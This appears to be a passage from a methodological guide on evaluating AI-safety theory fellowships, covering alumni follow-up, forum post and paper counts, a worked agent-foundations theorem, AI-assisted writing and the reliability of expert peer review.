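A list of highlights written soon after a program can also miss later successes. Mateusz Bagiński, who spent the 2024 fellowship on the concepts behind goal-directed thinking, was not among the six but later designed AFFINE's seminar. PIBBSS published each retrospective before the following summer's round, too soon to know who would stay. The call for the summer 2026 fellowship from Principles of Intelligence lists the kinds of places past fellows have gone but gives no numbers, so the list would be true even if only one fellow had gone to each. A table with one row per fellow, updated every year or two, would be far more informative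 and would take little work, because PIBBSS already knows these people.

Refine had only five participants, so it would be even easier to follow up. Adam Shimi's assessment, which gave the cohort its score of zero, stops in November 2022. Four years have passed since then, the longest of the three intervals suggested above. An evaluator would want to know whether other researchers used anything that came out of the participants' research bets, and whether the participant who wanted more training ever returned to alignment. A new agenda published by a participant in 2024 would not change the score for 2022, but it would be a reason to doubt that three months was long enough to judge.

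Removing names doesn't protect participants in a cohort of five, because anyone who knows the cohort could match "left the field" to a person. The evaluator should therefore use only what participants say about their work on their own professional pages, or ask them directly. If a participant has no such page, the evaluator should list them as "unknown" rather than infer their career from gossip or old forum posts.

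### When has a theorist left theory?

It is easier to tell whether alumni still work in AI safety than whether they still do theory. Many alumni of theory programs move into related research areas. For example, a fellow who spent six months defining agency might take a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. An evaluator could reasonably count this as either a success or a loss for theory.

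One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey gives a reason to count a move from theory to interpretability as a success. The respondent was trying to decompose neural networks into parts, so that interpretability could advance far enough "to enable research on agent foundations to start properly". On this plan, someone who cares about theory should do interpretability first. clem_acs, a researcher who has led a round of the PIBBSS fellowship, makes a related argument that fundamental work on agency, minds and learning benefits greatly from close contact with experiments and is likely to inform more practical research in the near future.

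Researchers could argue that almost any interpretability project will eventually help theory. AFFINE's organisers worry about this kind of move towards tractable work, and a researcher who has made it will usually have a sincere explanation of why it serves the original goal. PIBBSS's fellows have moved in this direction. PIBBSS noted more engagement with present-day machine-learning systems in its 2024 round than in the previous one, and said it wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in future.

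An evaluator can ask a former fellow which theoretical question their current work might settle, and what result would change their mind about it. A fellow who can answer both is probably still working on the theory by other means. One who can't may be doing excellent research, but it belongs under "other alignment research". Whether that counts as a success depends on the program's aim. Matthew Clarke's move was a success for PIBBSS, which wants scientists from other fields to bring their methods to AI safety. If a Dovetail fellow made a similar move and dropped agent foundations, Dovetail would have helped train a useful researcher without adding one to the field it is trying to build.

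Alumni who take jobs at AI companies may make AI more capable as well as safer. The LinkedIn dataset's compiler estimated that about 4.5% of the people in it, or around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The line between safety and capabilities work isn't always clear to alumni themselves. According to MATS, some alumni on company safety teams ticked both alignment and capabilities in its survey. Another respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join a team at Anthropic that builds models with deliberate flaws in order to study them. The respondent hoped to contribute to useful alignment work, but also to gain experience and savings. A theory program would have to record this as a researcher leaving theory, at least for now. It shouldn't treat the move as a personal failure, and the respondent might be back by the 48-month follow-up with a better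 idea of what real systems are like.

University researchers can change their work completely while keeping the same job title. Liokumovich was an assistant professor before the fellowship and remained one. The 2023 round included an assistant professor of law who, according to PIBBSS, moved into alignment with a paper on how liability law could reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Staff pages would show no change for either of them. For programs that recruit established academics, the evaluator has to look at recent papers and ask how people spend their research time.

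Unpaid independent work is even harder to classify. Few organisations employ people to do agent foundations, so a rule that counts only jobs would make a theory program look worse than an equally good program for engineers. But "independent researcher" can describe someone working full-time on a grant or someone who occasionally reads papers in their spare time. The 29% in the MATS survey who were doing independent research may include both. If the evaluator excluded them all, about 35 of the 157 alumni would still count as known successes, and the bounds would fall from 36–90% to 22–76%.

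An evaluator who counts hours doesn't have to accept or reject the whole group. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who still thought about alignment in their spare time. They would not meet the example program's standard of half their working time, but the evaluator should still record the hours they spend. Someone who lives on savings and works on a proof four days a week would meet that standard. The evaluator should also ask how long the arrangement can last. Another respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful, which suggests that some people who count as independent researchers at six months will have left by 18 months.

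### The example program after 18 months

Suppose the example program contacts its 10 fellows after 18 months and eight reply. Six of them work in AI safety, and two of those six do theoretical alignment research. The organisers could truthfully announce that 75% of the fellows who replied were working in AI safety. A table of all 10 fellows would be less flattering but more useful, because it would also show how few do theoretical alignment research and how many didn't reply.

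| Work at 18 months | Known fellows | Possible total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment research | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Other AI safety work | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Outside AI safety | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Unknown | 2 | |

Between 60% and 80% of the fellows are in AI safety, so most are, whatever the two missing fellows are doing. Between 20% and 40% do theory, and here the missing fellows matter a great deal, because the program needs at least three successful theorists to pass its final check six months later. If both do theory, the program has four candidates and may well pass. If neither does, it has two and will fail unless someone returns to theory by then.

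The organisers should therefore spend their remaining effort on finding those two people. If a public staff page shows that one now works for an insurance company, the possible number of theorists falls to two or three, and the last missing person may determine whether the program continues. The organisers should decide beforehand how to count someone they never find. Counting that person as a miss is sensible for the final check, because it gives the organisers a reason to keep in touch with fellows who have drifted away. But the same rule would be unfair in a comparison with the near-miss applicants, who have less reason to answer and would be counted as misses more often merely because they are harder to reach.

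The organisers also need to look more closely at the four fellows in other AI safety work before calling them a success or a disappointment. If two of them work in interpretability and can name the theoretical question they hope to settle, the organisers might reasonably list them separately, without adding them to the count of theorists. If MATS would have prepared all four just as well for their current jobs, the two known theorists are the only outcomes that could justify a separate program for theory.

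## Using forum posts and papers as measures of output

The final check for the example program is whether each fellow has written up a problem or result that deserves a month of another researcher's time. Someone has to read the writing to judge that. Counting posts and papers is much quicker, and programs often report counts, but the number depends on which kinds of writing the evaluator includes and how the organisers ran the program.

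### What posts and papers show

A fellow can publish a forum post the day they finish it. The post can contain an unfinished idea, a failed proof or a question, and the people who comment are often specialists. A comment from a theorist who has found a gap is more useful to an evaluator than the post's score, especially if the fellow replied, because the exchange shows whether they can defend the idea.

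Votes show how much readers liked a post, which depends partly on its quality but also on the topic, the author's reputation and how many people could follow the argument. Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine*, the Alignment Forum's index of posts about the Refine program, illustrates this. The three highest scores (51, 45 and 29) belong to Adam Shimi's posts about the program itself. The eight listed posts by participants score between 12 and 23. The highest of these discusses a course on machine-learning safety, while two research proposals by Paul Bricman have 17 points each. Shimi's retrospective scored three times as high as either proposal because more people had a reason to read it, so the scores don't measure the posts' relative value.

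Five of those eight posts have no comments on the Alignment Forum. They may have some on LessWrong, where more people can comment, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a post received expert feedback just because experts could have given it.

The word "paper" covers work that has had different amounts of review. A preprint is a paper posted online before any referee has approved it. Servers such as arXiv screen submissions for topic and basic standards, but don't check the proofs. Workshop papers usually get a light review, and many workshops welcome unfinished work. Conferences are the main refereed outlet in machine learning. Several anonymous reviewers read each paper against a deadline, and the authors can usually respond. Journals are slower, often taking a year or more, but their referees have more time to check a proof and can send a paper back repeatedly.

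Peer review brings in readers whom the author didn't choose, but in theoretical work these readers may not know the question or see why it matters. A rejection can mean that a proof is wrong or that a reviewer saw no use for a correct one, so the evaluator should ask to see the reviews. Theoretical alignment work can still be accepted. For example, the theorem by Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models, which is close to the centre of agent foundations, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

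### Dovetail's first cohort

Altair's retrospective on Dovetail's first round, *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, is unusually frank about output. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow came from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp. After about three months, the main results visible to outsiders were LessWrong posts and a website with a wiki about the research agenda. Altair also hoped for less visible gains in the fellows' research skill and ties to the field. He set up a chat server and invited outside researchers, and the fellows began arranging their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together.

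The fellows wrote eight posts. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that nobody had yet formalised. One fellow also published three "shortforms", which are notes shorter than a post, so the total is eight or eleven depending on whether the evaluator counts them.

By mid-February, Altair had spent about $24,000 of a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund on the fellows, paying them $25 an hour for roughly 1,000 hours of work. He also paid $2,600 for the website, $800 for graphic design, $240 for copy-editing, and $200 for running talks and editing the videos. The wages come to $3,000 and about 120 hours for each of the eight posts. The cost per post seems high because most of those hours went into learning the field. Altair was about to extend the fellowship by several months with the same people, who could then use what they had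 learned.

The cohort produced no papers. Altair says this was mainly because it had no results yet, although elsewhere he lists two posts as containing results. Presumably he meant results big enough for a paper. Even a candid author can use two standards for what counts as a result in the same document, which is a reason to describe each result instead of counting them.

He also partly blames himself, since he knows of researchers who have produced comparable results in three months. The four fellows all chose different projects, which limited collaboration and left him unable to follow the technical details of every project. He thought some of the fellows would have been equally happy on a shared project, and he wished he had asked for presentations a few weeks in. He also learned that writing skill is largely independent of research skill, so an evaluator who relies on written output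 will rate a good researcher who writes badly below a mediocre one who writes well.

Altair's other lesson was that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed. Dovetail's latest round lasts ten weeks, according to its listing, *Research Fellowship (2026)*. If he is right, a lack of papers at the end of that round would be almost no evidence of how well the round went.

### A theorem from the 2025–26 cohort

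Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025. The announcement *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* scheduled his public talk for 31 January 2026. His preprint, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), is dated four days after that date and extends the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues.

The original proof works by questioning an agent about its environment. Suppose the questioner wants to know the probability *p* that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They give the agent a goal that it meets if it starts by going left and the transition happens at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or if it starts by going right and the transition happens more than *k* times. A competent agent starts with whichever move is more likely to succeed. The questioner repeats this for every *k*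 from 0 to *n* and finds the point where the agent's first move changes. That point is close to *pn*, so dividing it by *n* gives an estimate of *p*. Doing the same for every transition reconstructs the whole environment, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes removes both assumptions. His agent may randomise, provided its success rate on each goal is more than half the best achievable rate. The proof needs that condition because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would achieve half the best rate while revealing nothing. For an agent within 20% of the best rate, with *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, his formula gives an error of at most about 0.087. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise, and that the error for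 these agents shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

The result for partly hidden environments is weaker than the title suggests. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After its first move, the agent in the proof does best by moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes explains all this and leaves goals about observations for future work, but an evaluator who counted the paper without reading it would miss this limit.

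Dovetail's leaders have published too. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the best policy for a single goal reveals about the environment. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. If all environments are equally likely at first, each policy is best in an equal share of them, so learning which one is best provides *n* log *m* bits of information. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. Altair had earlier written in his retrospective that he had not produced a result in three years of research. An evaluator counting Dovetail's papers would have found none at that point and two a year later.

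Both papers are preprints. The other four talks in the announcement covered computational mechanics, world models, the reward hypothesis and the structure of robust policies. Three of the four fellows who gave those talks had described their projects as an explainer, a series of posts or a digest of known results, so a count of papers would leave out most of the cohort's work.

Cifuentes was faster than one would expect from Altair's experience, probably because he began with a published theorem whose assumptions were already listed, so he knew what would count as progress. A fellow trying to define agency has no such list. If a program rewarded papers, its fellows would soon learn to look for theorems to extend. AFFINE's organisers object to this drift towards tractable problems.

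### How a program's design creates the count

Refine's participants wrote around 25 posts, partly because Refine scheduled days for writing them. The first of these days came after a week of reading and exercises. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* describes the third, for which Shimi announced on a Monday that posts were due on Friday. He wanted participants to seek feedback, and until October he was putting less weight on making the ideas easy for outsiders to follow. One participant was trying out a support role and wrote nothing for the third day. If the other four each wrote one post for it, and all five wrote one on each of the two earlier days, the schedule accounts for 14 posts.

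The unit of output can also change. In *Refine what helped me write more*, a participant credits his higher output to writing shortforms instead of posts, leaving drafts to sit for a while, writing with other people and lowering his expectations. These are sensible ways to get ideas onto the page, but they also raise the count without requiring more ideas.

Suppose the organisers of the example program hold one such day a month, and all 10 fellows publish each time. The program produces 60 posts at $5,000 each. Without the schedule, the same fellows might have written 15 posts at $20,000 each. The cheaper posts aren't necessarily worse, since some people need a deadline, but nobody could tell from the cost per post which version taught the fellows more.

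The type of research has an even larger effect. MATS reported that 75% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension had published in some form, whether a paper, a forum post or a codebase. In the summary of its report, MATS wrote that 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, but in the body it wrote that 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. If the percentages describe all 36 scholars, the first version means about 15 people and the second about 21.

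Neither figure is a fair target for a theory program. MATS had chosen the 36 participants from 50 applicants, partly for the quality of their research plans, and the participants had spent ten weeks in the main program before starting a four-month extension. Most MATS research was empirical. More recently, Anthropic has reported that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellows program since early 2025 have published work from the program, but the examples Anthropic gives are mostly tools and experiments on trained models.

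Altair explains why empirical programs produce papers sooner. In three months, someone can form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment and write a coherent paper, even if the result surprises them. A theorist who fails to prove a conjecture in that time usually has much less to submit. Comparing Dovetail's zero papers from four fellows with Anthropic's 65% therefore doesn't show which program trained its fellows better.

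### Should theorists write papers at all?

Altair thinks the LessWrong community's habit of not publishing academically is mostly a mistake, because it makes the work hard for other researchers to recognise. But he aims to get results first and turn them into papers afterwards. He suspects that a skilled writer could have turned the first cohort's material into papers, but that those papers would mostly have wasted their readers' time.

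He is also open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results. The argument has some merit, because to write a paper, an author has to state the theorem exactly, list its assumptions and find out who has already proved something similar. Many weak ideas fail at that stage. The drawback is that fellows may drop questions that can't reach that stage within the program, and PIBBSS had already suspected that academic incentives were delaying its fellows' writing.

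Altair's case for posts rests mainly on explainers. He argues that academic incentives make papers harder to understand, so the field is short of good explanations. Writing an explainer also exposes the limits of the author's understanding. Altair concedes that explaining takes time away from new results. For an evaluator, though, a good explainer is direct evidence that a fellow has learned something, and the organisers can ask for one long before they can reasonably ask for a theorem.

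Some academics do read forum posts. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) builds on the idea of "selection-style" arguments, which John Wentworth set out on LessWrong in 2021. Nayebi works at Carnegie Mellon University and isn't writing for a forum audience. Harwood and colleagues also cite one of Altair's LessWrong posts for the agent structure problem. So a reasonable policy is to publish posts while an idea is still developing and write a paper once there is a theorem that other people might want to cite.

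### Signals that take longer

Citations are easy to count but vary widely in what they mean. Nayebi cites Cifuentes's paper and identifies its main limit, which is that the goals still refer to states the agent may not see. He then proves a different kind of result, that agents that predict their observations well need something like a memory of what the hidden state might be. This shows that a specialist read the paper closely enough to compare his own work with it, though he doesn't use its theorem in his proofs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate environments for AI agents, also includes Cifuentes in its references. Both citations count equally in a citation index, so the evaluator has to read the sentence containing each one. The evaluator should also list citations from the program's own staff separately.

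Use of a definition or theorem in later work is better evidence than citation. The 2025 theorem does well by this standard. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) adapts it to agents that model only the part of the environment their actions concern, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians alongside an open problem about recovering world models from behaviour. Several researchers were extending the theorem within a few months, so Cifuentes's work is part of an active line of research that the evaluator shouldn't credit him with starting.

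Each December, LessWrong starts a review in which members nominate, discuss and vote on posts from the previous calendar year, so even the newest posts are about eleven months old. The delay lets members judge a post by whether they still use its idea, which corrects for some of the excitement of the first week. But the voters are still largely the same community, and a technical post with only thirty competent readers may never get a nomination. Doing well in the review is therefore good evidence that a post mattered to people on the site, while absence from it is very weak evidence that the post failed.

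An evaluation should also record corrections. One Refine participant's post is titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". An evaluator could easily hold such a post against its author, but it may be the clearest sign in the list that someone learned something. Penalising corrections would lead participants to publish fewer of them and wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes.

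An author can also write a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Altair tried to hire contractors to do this for two older theorems about agents and world models. Many people were interested, but he decided that it would cost far more than it was worth. A formal check would establish that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe a real AI system. Most of the doubt about Cifuentes's theorem on hidden states concerns the choice of definition.

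### What AI tools have done to the count

Because of language models, an evaluator can no longer safely assume that a clearly written ten-page paper took its author weeks. A program that produced 20 papers in 2026 therefore hasn't necessarily done more research than one that produced 10 in 2022.

AI agents can now draft whole papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write papers on questions that human researchers had already studied, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions. A program could use a similar review before counting a manuscript, because a simple count includes finished manuscripts that don't answer their research questions.

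LessWrong and arXiv have changed their rules in response to the growing volume of text. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators allowed authors to use language models as writing assistants, but told them to edit the text substantially and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting survey and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Researchers can still post papers that prove theorems. Conceptual researchers who mainly write long arguments may now find it harder to post preprints, which makes preprint counts even less suitable for comparing conceptual fellows with mathematical ones.

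Programs can ask fellows to state how they used AI. Kirgis and colleagues do this in a few lines that list tasks such as copy-editing, coding help and log analysis, and they take full responsibility for the contents. For a theory fellow, it matters most whether the fellow or the AI thought of the definition and found the proof. Using AI for either needn't disqualify the work, but it changes what the work shows about the fellow. A half-hour conversation at a whiteboard will usually reveal whether the fellow understands the work. Formal proofs are also worth reconsidering, because AI systems have become much better at writing them since Altair gave up on his plan.

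### A recording sheet

The evaluator can keep a short sheet on each output instead of a total count. The sheet should cover what the author claims, what is new, who has checked it, who has used it and whether the author has abandoned the idea. It is hardest to find out whether an idea was abandoned, because papers rarely mention failed approaches. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format for research records that keeps dead ends, along with the original hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. A theory program could ask for the same information in a paragraph.

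Here is the sheet for Cifuentes's paper.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Preprint dated 4 February 2026, following a public talk |
| Claim | An agent that does well enough on a large set of goals reveals its environment's transition probabilities, even if it acts partly at random and can't see the true state |
| What is new | Extends the 2025 theorem to random policies and hidden states, and shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise |
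| Main limit | Goals refer to true states, so the result may fail for goals about observations |
| Checked by whom | No journal or conference named; no formal proof recorded. The proof for simpler goals attaches two success probabilities to the wrong goals, which swapping the labels repairs |
| Used by whom | Nayebi compares his own results with it; *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it |
| Abandoned or not | The paper names a next step, on goals about observations; ask the author at the next follow-up |
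| Use of AI | Ask the author |

The mislabelled probabilities are a small error that anyone who works through the proof can fix. They are worth recording because they show what kind of checking the paper still needs. A theorist could probably do that checking in a day or two, far less time than it would take to decide whether the theorem matters.

If the 10 fellows in the example program produce three outputs each, the organisers will have 30 sheets. They can fill in the claim and the novelty with each fellow during the last week, while everyone remembers the details, and leave the entries on use and abandonment for the follow-ups at 18 and 48 months. Fellows shouldn't be marked down for dropping an idea after two months if they can explain why it failed. If nobody, including the author, has mentioned an idea in four years, it probably didn't lead to further work, even if it received many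 votes in its first week.

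## Asking experts to judge the research and the researchers

The recording sheet for Cifuentes's paper has no entry for how good the paper is. Only someone who knows the field can judge that, so evaluators turn to experts once they have learned what they can from votes, citations and totals. They usually ask an expert to rate a piece of work, the promise of the person who wrote it, or the research direction it belongs to. These ratings can differ widely. A theorist might think that a proof is correct and clever, that its author is promising, and that the research direction is a waste of time. An evaluator who asks only whether a fellow was any good will get a mixture of the three ratings and won't be able to separate them afterwards.

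### What experts have said about fellows

In its retrospective on the 2024 round, PIBBSS reports that one mentor described some of the research as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). This is more informative than ordinary praise because the mentor ranked the paper and didn't put it at the top. But the ranking's meaning depends on which other papers the mentor had in mind, since beating 70% of the papers at a leading conference is much harder than beating 70% of everything people post online about interpretability.

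PIBBSS names neither the mentor nor the paper. If the mentor had supervised the project, they knew the work well but had also helped to shape it. PIBBSS also chose which remark to quote, and the retrospective gives no percentile for the other projects. Six of eight mentors rated outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, but a 7 means little without knowing what the same mentors would give an ordinary project. An evaluator could learn much more by asking such a mentor to name two published papers slightly better than the fellow's and two slightly worse.

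Refine's evidence concerned participants' understanding of the problem. Adam Shimi gave researchers' praise of participants more weight than their criticism because the field is so critical. His reasoning is sound for a single comment, but several criticisms can offset a compliment. Suppose researchers praise 30% of the participants who understand the problem well and 10% of those who don't, and criticise the rest. One compliment then triples the odds that a participant understands the problem. One criticism lowers the odds by only about a fifth, because the researchers also criticise most participants who understand it. But four independent criticisms and one compliment leave the odds almost where they started (3 × 0.78⁴ ≈ 1.1).

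Conjecture didn't publish a count of either kind of comment, so readers can't do this calculation for Refine. They also can't tell how long each researcher had spent with a participant.

### How well first impressions of people hold up

An appendix to Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) makes a rare attempt to compare early judgements with later ones. An anonymous senior safety researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. Sixty of them had been juniors who already wanted to work on AI safety, and their ratings rose by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

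So the researcher's first impressions were neither too kind nor too harsh on average, but they were often wrong about individuals. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the ratings moved by more than 1.37 points, which is a lot because most ratings fell between 5 and 8.

The appendix doesn't give the spread of the ratings themselves, so it's unclear how well first impressions predicted the later ratings. If the ratings had the same standard deviation *s* at both times, the correlation between early and late ratings was 1 − 1.37²/(2*s*²). That is about 0.58 if *s* = 1.5, which would make a first impression moderately useful, but about 0.06 if *s* = 1, which would make it almost worthless.

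The two people the researcher now rates highest at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those who made the best first impressions mostly kept their ratings or slipped slightly, while those who made poor ones varied more and tended to rise. Noisy ratings normally move somewhat towards the middle, because an extreme score usually includes some luck. The researcher still judged themselves pretty bad at spotting great people from a single meeting.

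They also warned against taking the numbers too seriously, because the raters were guessing years later at their early impressions. Someone who knows how a career turned out may remember being more impressed than they were, in which case the real changes were larger. Part of the change may also reflect people improving rather than mistakes by the raters.

These results suggest that early ratings are better for judging a cohort than for picking out individuals. If each of the example program's 10 fellows received a rating that was off by 1.37 points, independently of the others, the cohort's average would be off by only about 0.43. The errors wouldn't average out this way if the judges shared a bias, for example towards fellows who talk like them. An organiser who used early ratings to decide which fellows get more funding could easily pass over the best one.

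A mentor who has worked with a fellow for months knows more about them than someone who has met them once, but may still be quite uncertain. Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to assess than their current skill. People's performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. Fellows may likewise look weaker if their mentor is too busy to give them much attention.

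Chan was told at a workshop in 2015 that he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety, but he later became a researcher in the field. Such stories show that a discouraging verdict can be wrong, but not how often, because they come from people who succeeded.

### How far reviewers agree about papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much a verdict on a paper depends on who gives it, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 23% of 882 papers when the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. Committees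 that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of them. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Many of these papers were close calls. The 2021 figure falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement, such as when one committee rejected a paper and the other only just accepted it. When two committees disagreed, the organisers later showed each chair the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

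The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a problem for a program whose organizers expect most of its value to come from one or two exceptional fellows.

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score in 2014 into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After removing leniency, shared quality and personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27). If reviewers were independent, the average scores of two panels of three should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The real committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their average scores had a correlation of only 0.55. Adding judges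 therefore seems to help less than this calculation suggests.

Discussion doesn't seem to help much either. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.575 for reviewers' first scores and 0.586 at the end. People on the same panel may persuade each other without getting any closer to what a second panel would have decided.

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references. They also looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference and found no significant correlation with review scores among accepted papers (0.05), though rejected papers with higher scores did tend to be cited more. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers is partly expected, since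 those papers had already passed the same filter, but a program should still trust a panel more when it calls work weak than when it calls work outstanding.

Newer estimates are similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and estimated disagreement at 20–25% for 2017 to 2025. These estimates are exploratory, and the method somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer rated one of two papers higher, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

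### Does this apply to theory?

Most of this evidence comes from a field where reviewers fill in the same form and have seen many similar papers. *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018) describes an experiment closer to theory, at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms, in which two committees of 12 people, matched for seniority and topic, each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track. But this was the conference's more practical track, and the experiment did not include the theoretical one.

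Theorists can disagree about correctness, even though they might be expected to agree more than other reviewers because they can check a proof. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) quotes a claim that mathematicians are very good at agreeing on whether a proof is convincing and calls it somewhat exaggerated, because standards of rigour change over time and readers differ in competence. Mathematicians can also miss errors. Some of the disagreements at NeurIPS arose because only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a close earlier result. Pointing out the problem usually ends that kind of disagreement, so a panel should share suspected errors before settling its scores for correctness.

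Alignment theorists probably agree less about importance than NeurIPS reviewers do, because they have different views of what progress would look like. A small panel of specialists might still do better than conference reviewers who know little about the topic. The conference figures are a reasonable starting point, but a program should measure how much its own judges agree.

Judges may agree more when they compare papers than when they score them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2024 study of mathematical beauty by Sa, Alcock, Inglis and Tanswell, who suggest that mathematicians may have different absolute standards and still agree about which objects are more beautiful. If the same is true of research quality, one theorist's 5 and another's 8 could reflect the same opinion of a paper. The evaluator can check this by asking both theorists to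 rank the same papers.

### When experts reject the whole direction

Ranking doesn't help if a judge thinks every paper in the set is useless. One commenter on Chan's post wrote that many AI safety researchers consider most of some colleagues' work approximately useless, or even harmful. The commenter added that it is easy to confuse an opinion of a research direction with an opinion of the person pursuing it.

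Agent foundations is especially exposed to this problem. Its supporters include Alex Altair and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Replying as the leader of a PIBBSS fellowship to someone who had reservations about PIBBSS, clem_acs said that breakthroughs in understanding agency and minds were possible and would be valuable in many scenarios. But clem_acs also said they were much more optimistic about such "blue sky" research than most people.

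Sceptics have two main arguments. One is that theory may arrive too late. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks learning to approach the problem probably takes years, so someone who expects dangerous AI within three years might prefer to fund work on existing models. The other is that theorems about idealised agents may not apply to the systems companies build. Dovetail treats whether they will apply as a separate bet, so both sides see a gap between the theory and real systems but disagree about the chance of closing it. Supporters reply that a theory which holds for many kinds of system would remain useful when today's models are obsolete, and that experiments on today's models may be weak evidence about much more capable ones.

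A judge's view of these arguments can affect the score more than anything in the fellow's paper. Suppose half of the available experts would give a good agent foundations paper 8 out of 10 because they believe in the approach, and the other half would give it 2. An evaluator who picks three experts at random has a one in four chance of getting three who agree. The paper's average could be 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending only on which experts were picked. An organiser who picks the experts can therefore choose the score, even if every expert answers honestly.

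It is better to ask both sympathetic and sceptical experts, and to report their answers separately. The five researchers who agreed to assess Refine all worked in alignment, so even a unanimous verdict from them would have had limited value to a funder who doubted conceptual research altogether. But a panel of sceptics would tell the organisers almost nothing about whether they had taught theory well. clem_acs agreed that PIBBSS should publish how it selects applicants and prioritises research, and similarly hoped that people outside AI safety would respond too.

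### A panel for the example program

The example program already has three outside theorists for its early and final checks, and at least one of them disagrees with its approach. To assess the research more fully, it could add a second sceptic who can follow the mathematics, so that two judges work within the approach and two work outside it.

Each of the 10 fellows submits one piece of work, and the evaluator finds a comparison piece for each by someone who wasn't a fellow. That person should have had about as much experience and time as the fellow, and the piece should be of the same type, so that experts aren't comparing a proof with an explainer. The evaluator could use recent forum posts and preprints by newcomers, but unpublished work from applicants who narrowly missed getting in would be better if they are willing to share it. The evaluator should choose the comparison pieces before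 seeing any scores and have someone outside the program check that they aren't unusually weak.

The evaluator then removes names, acknowledgements and any mention of the program, and puts all 20 pieces in the same format. This takes little work, but it is unclear how much difference hiding names makes. A controlled experiment at a data-mining conference tested this, but *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, by Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, raises problems with its statistical tests. In a field this small, judges will recognise some of the work anyway, so they should say which authors they think they recognise. The evaluator can then check whether the results change without those scores.

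The judges work alone and give each piece separate scores.

| Score | What the judge answers | How to read a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Do the conclusions follow, and which steps did you check yourself? | Someone has probably missed an error, so show both judges the disputed step |
| Novelty | What is the closest earlier work, and what does this piece add? | One judge may know a paper that the other doesn't, so compare their answers |
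| Relevance within the approach | If this approach can help with alignment, how much would this piece contribute? | The judges differ about the work itself |
| Relevance of the approach | How likely is this approach to help at all? | The judges differ about the field, so don't count this against the fellow |

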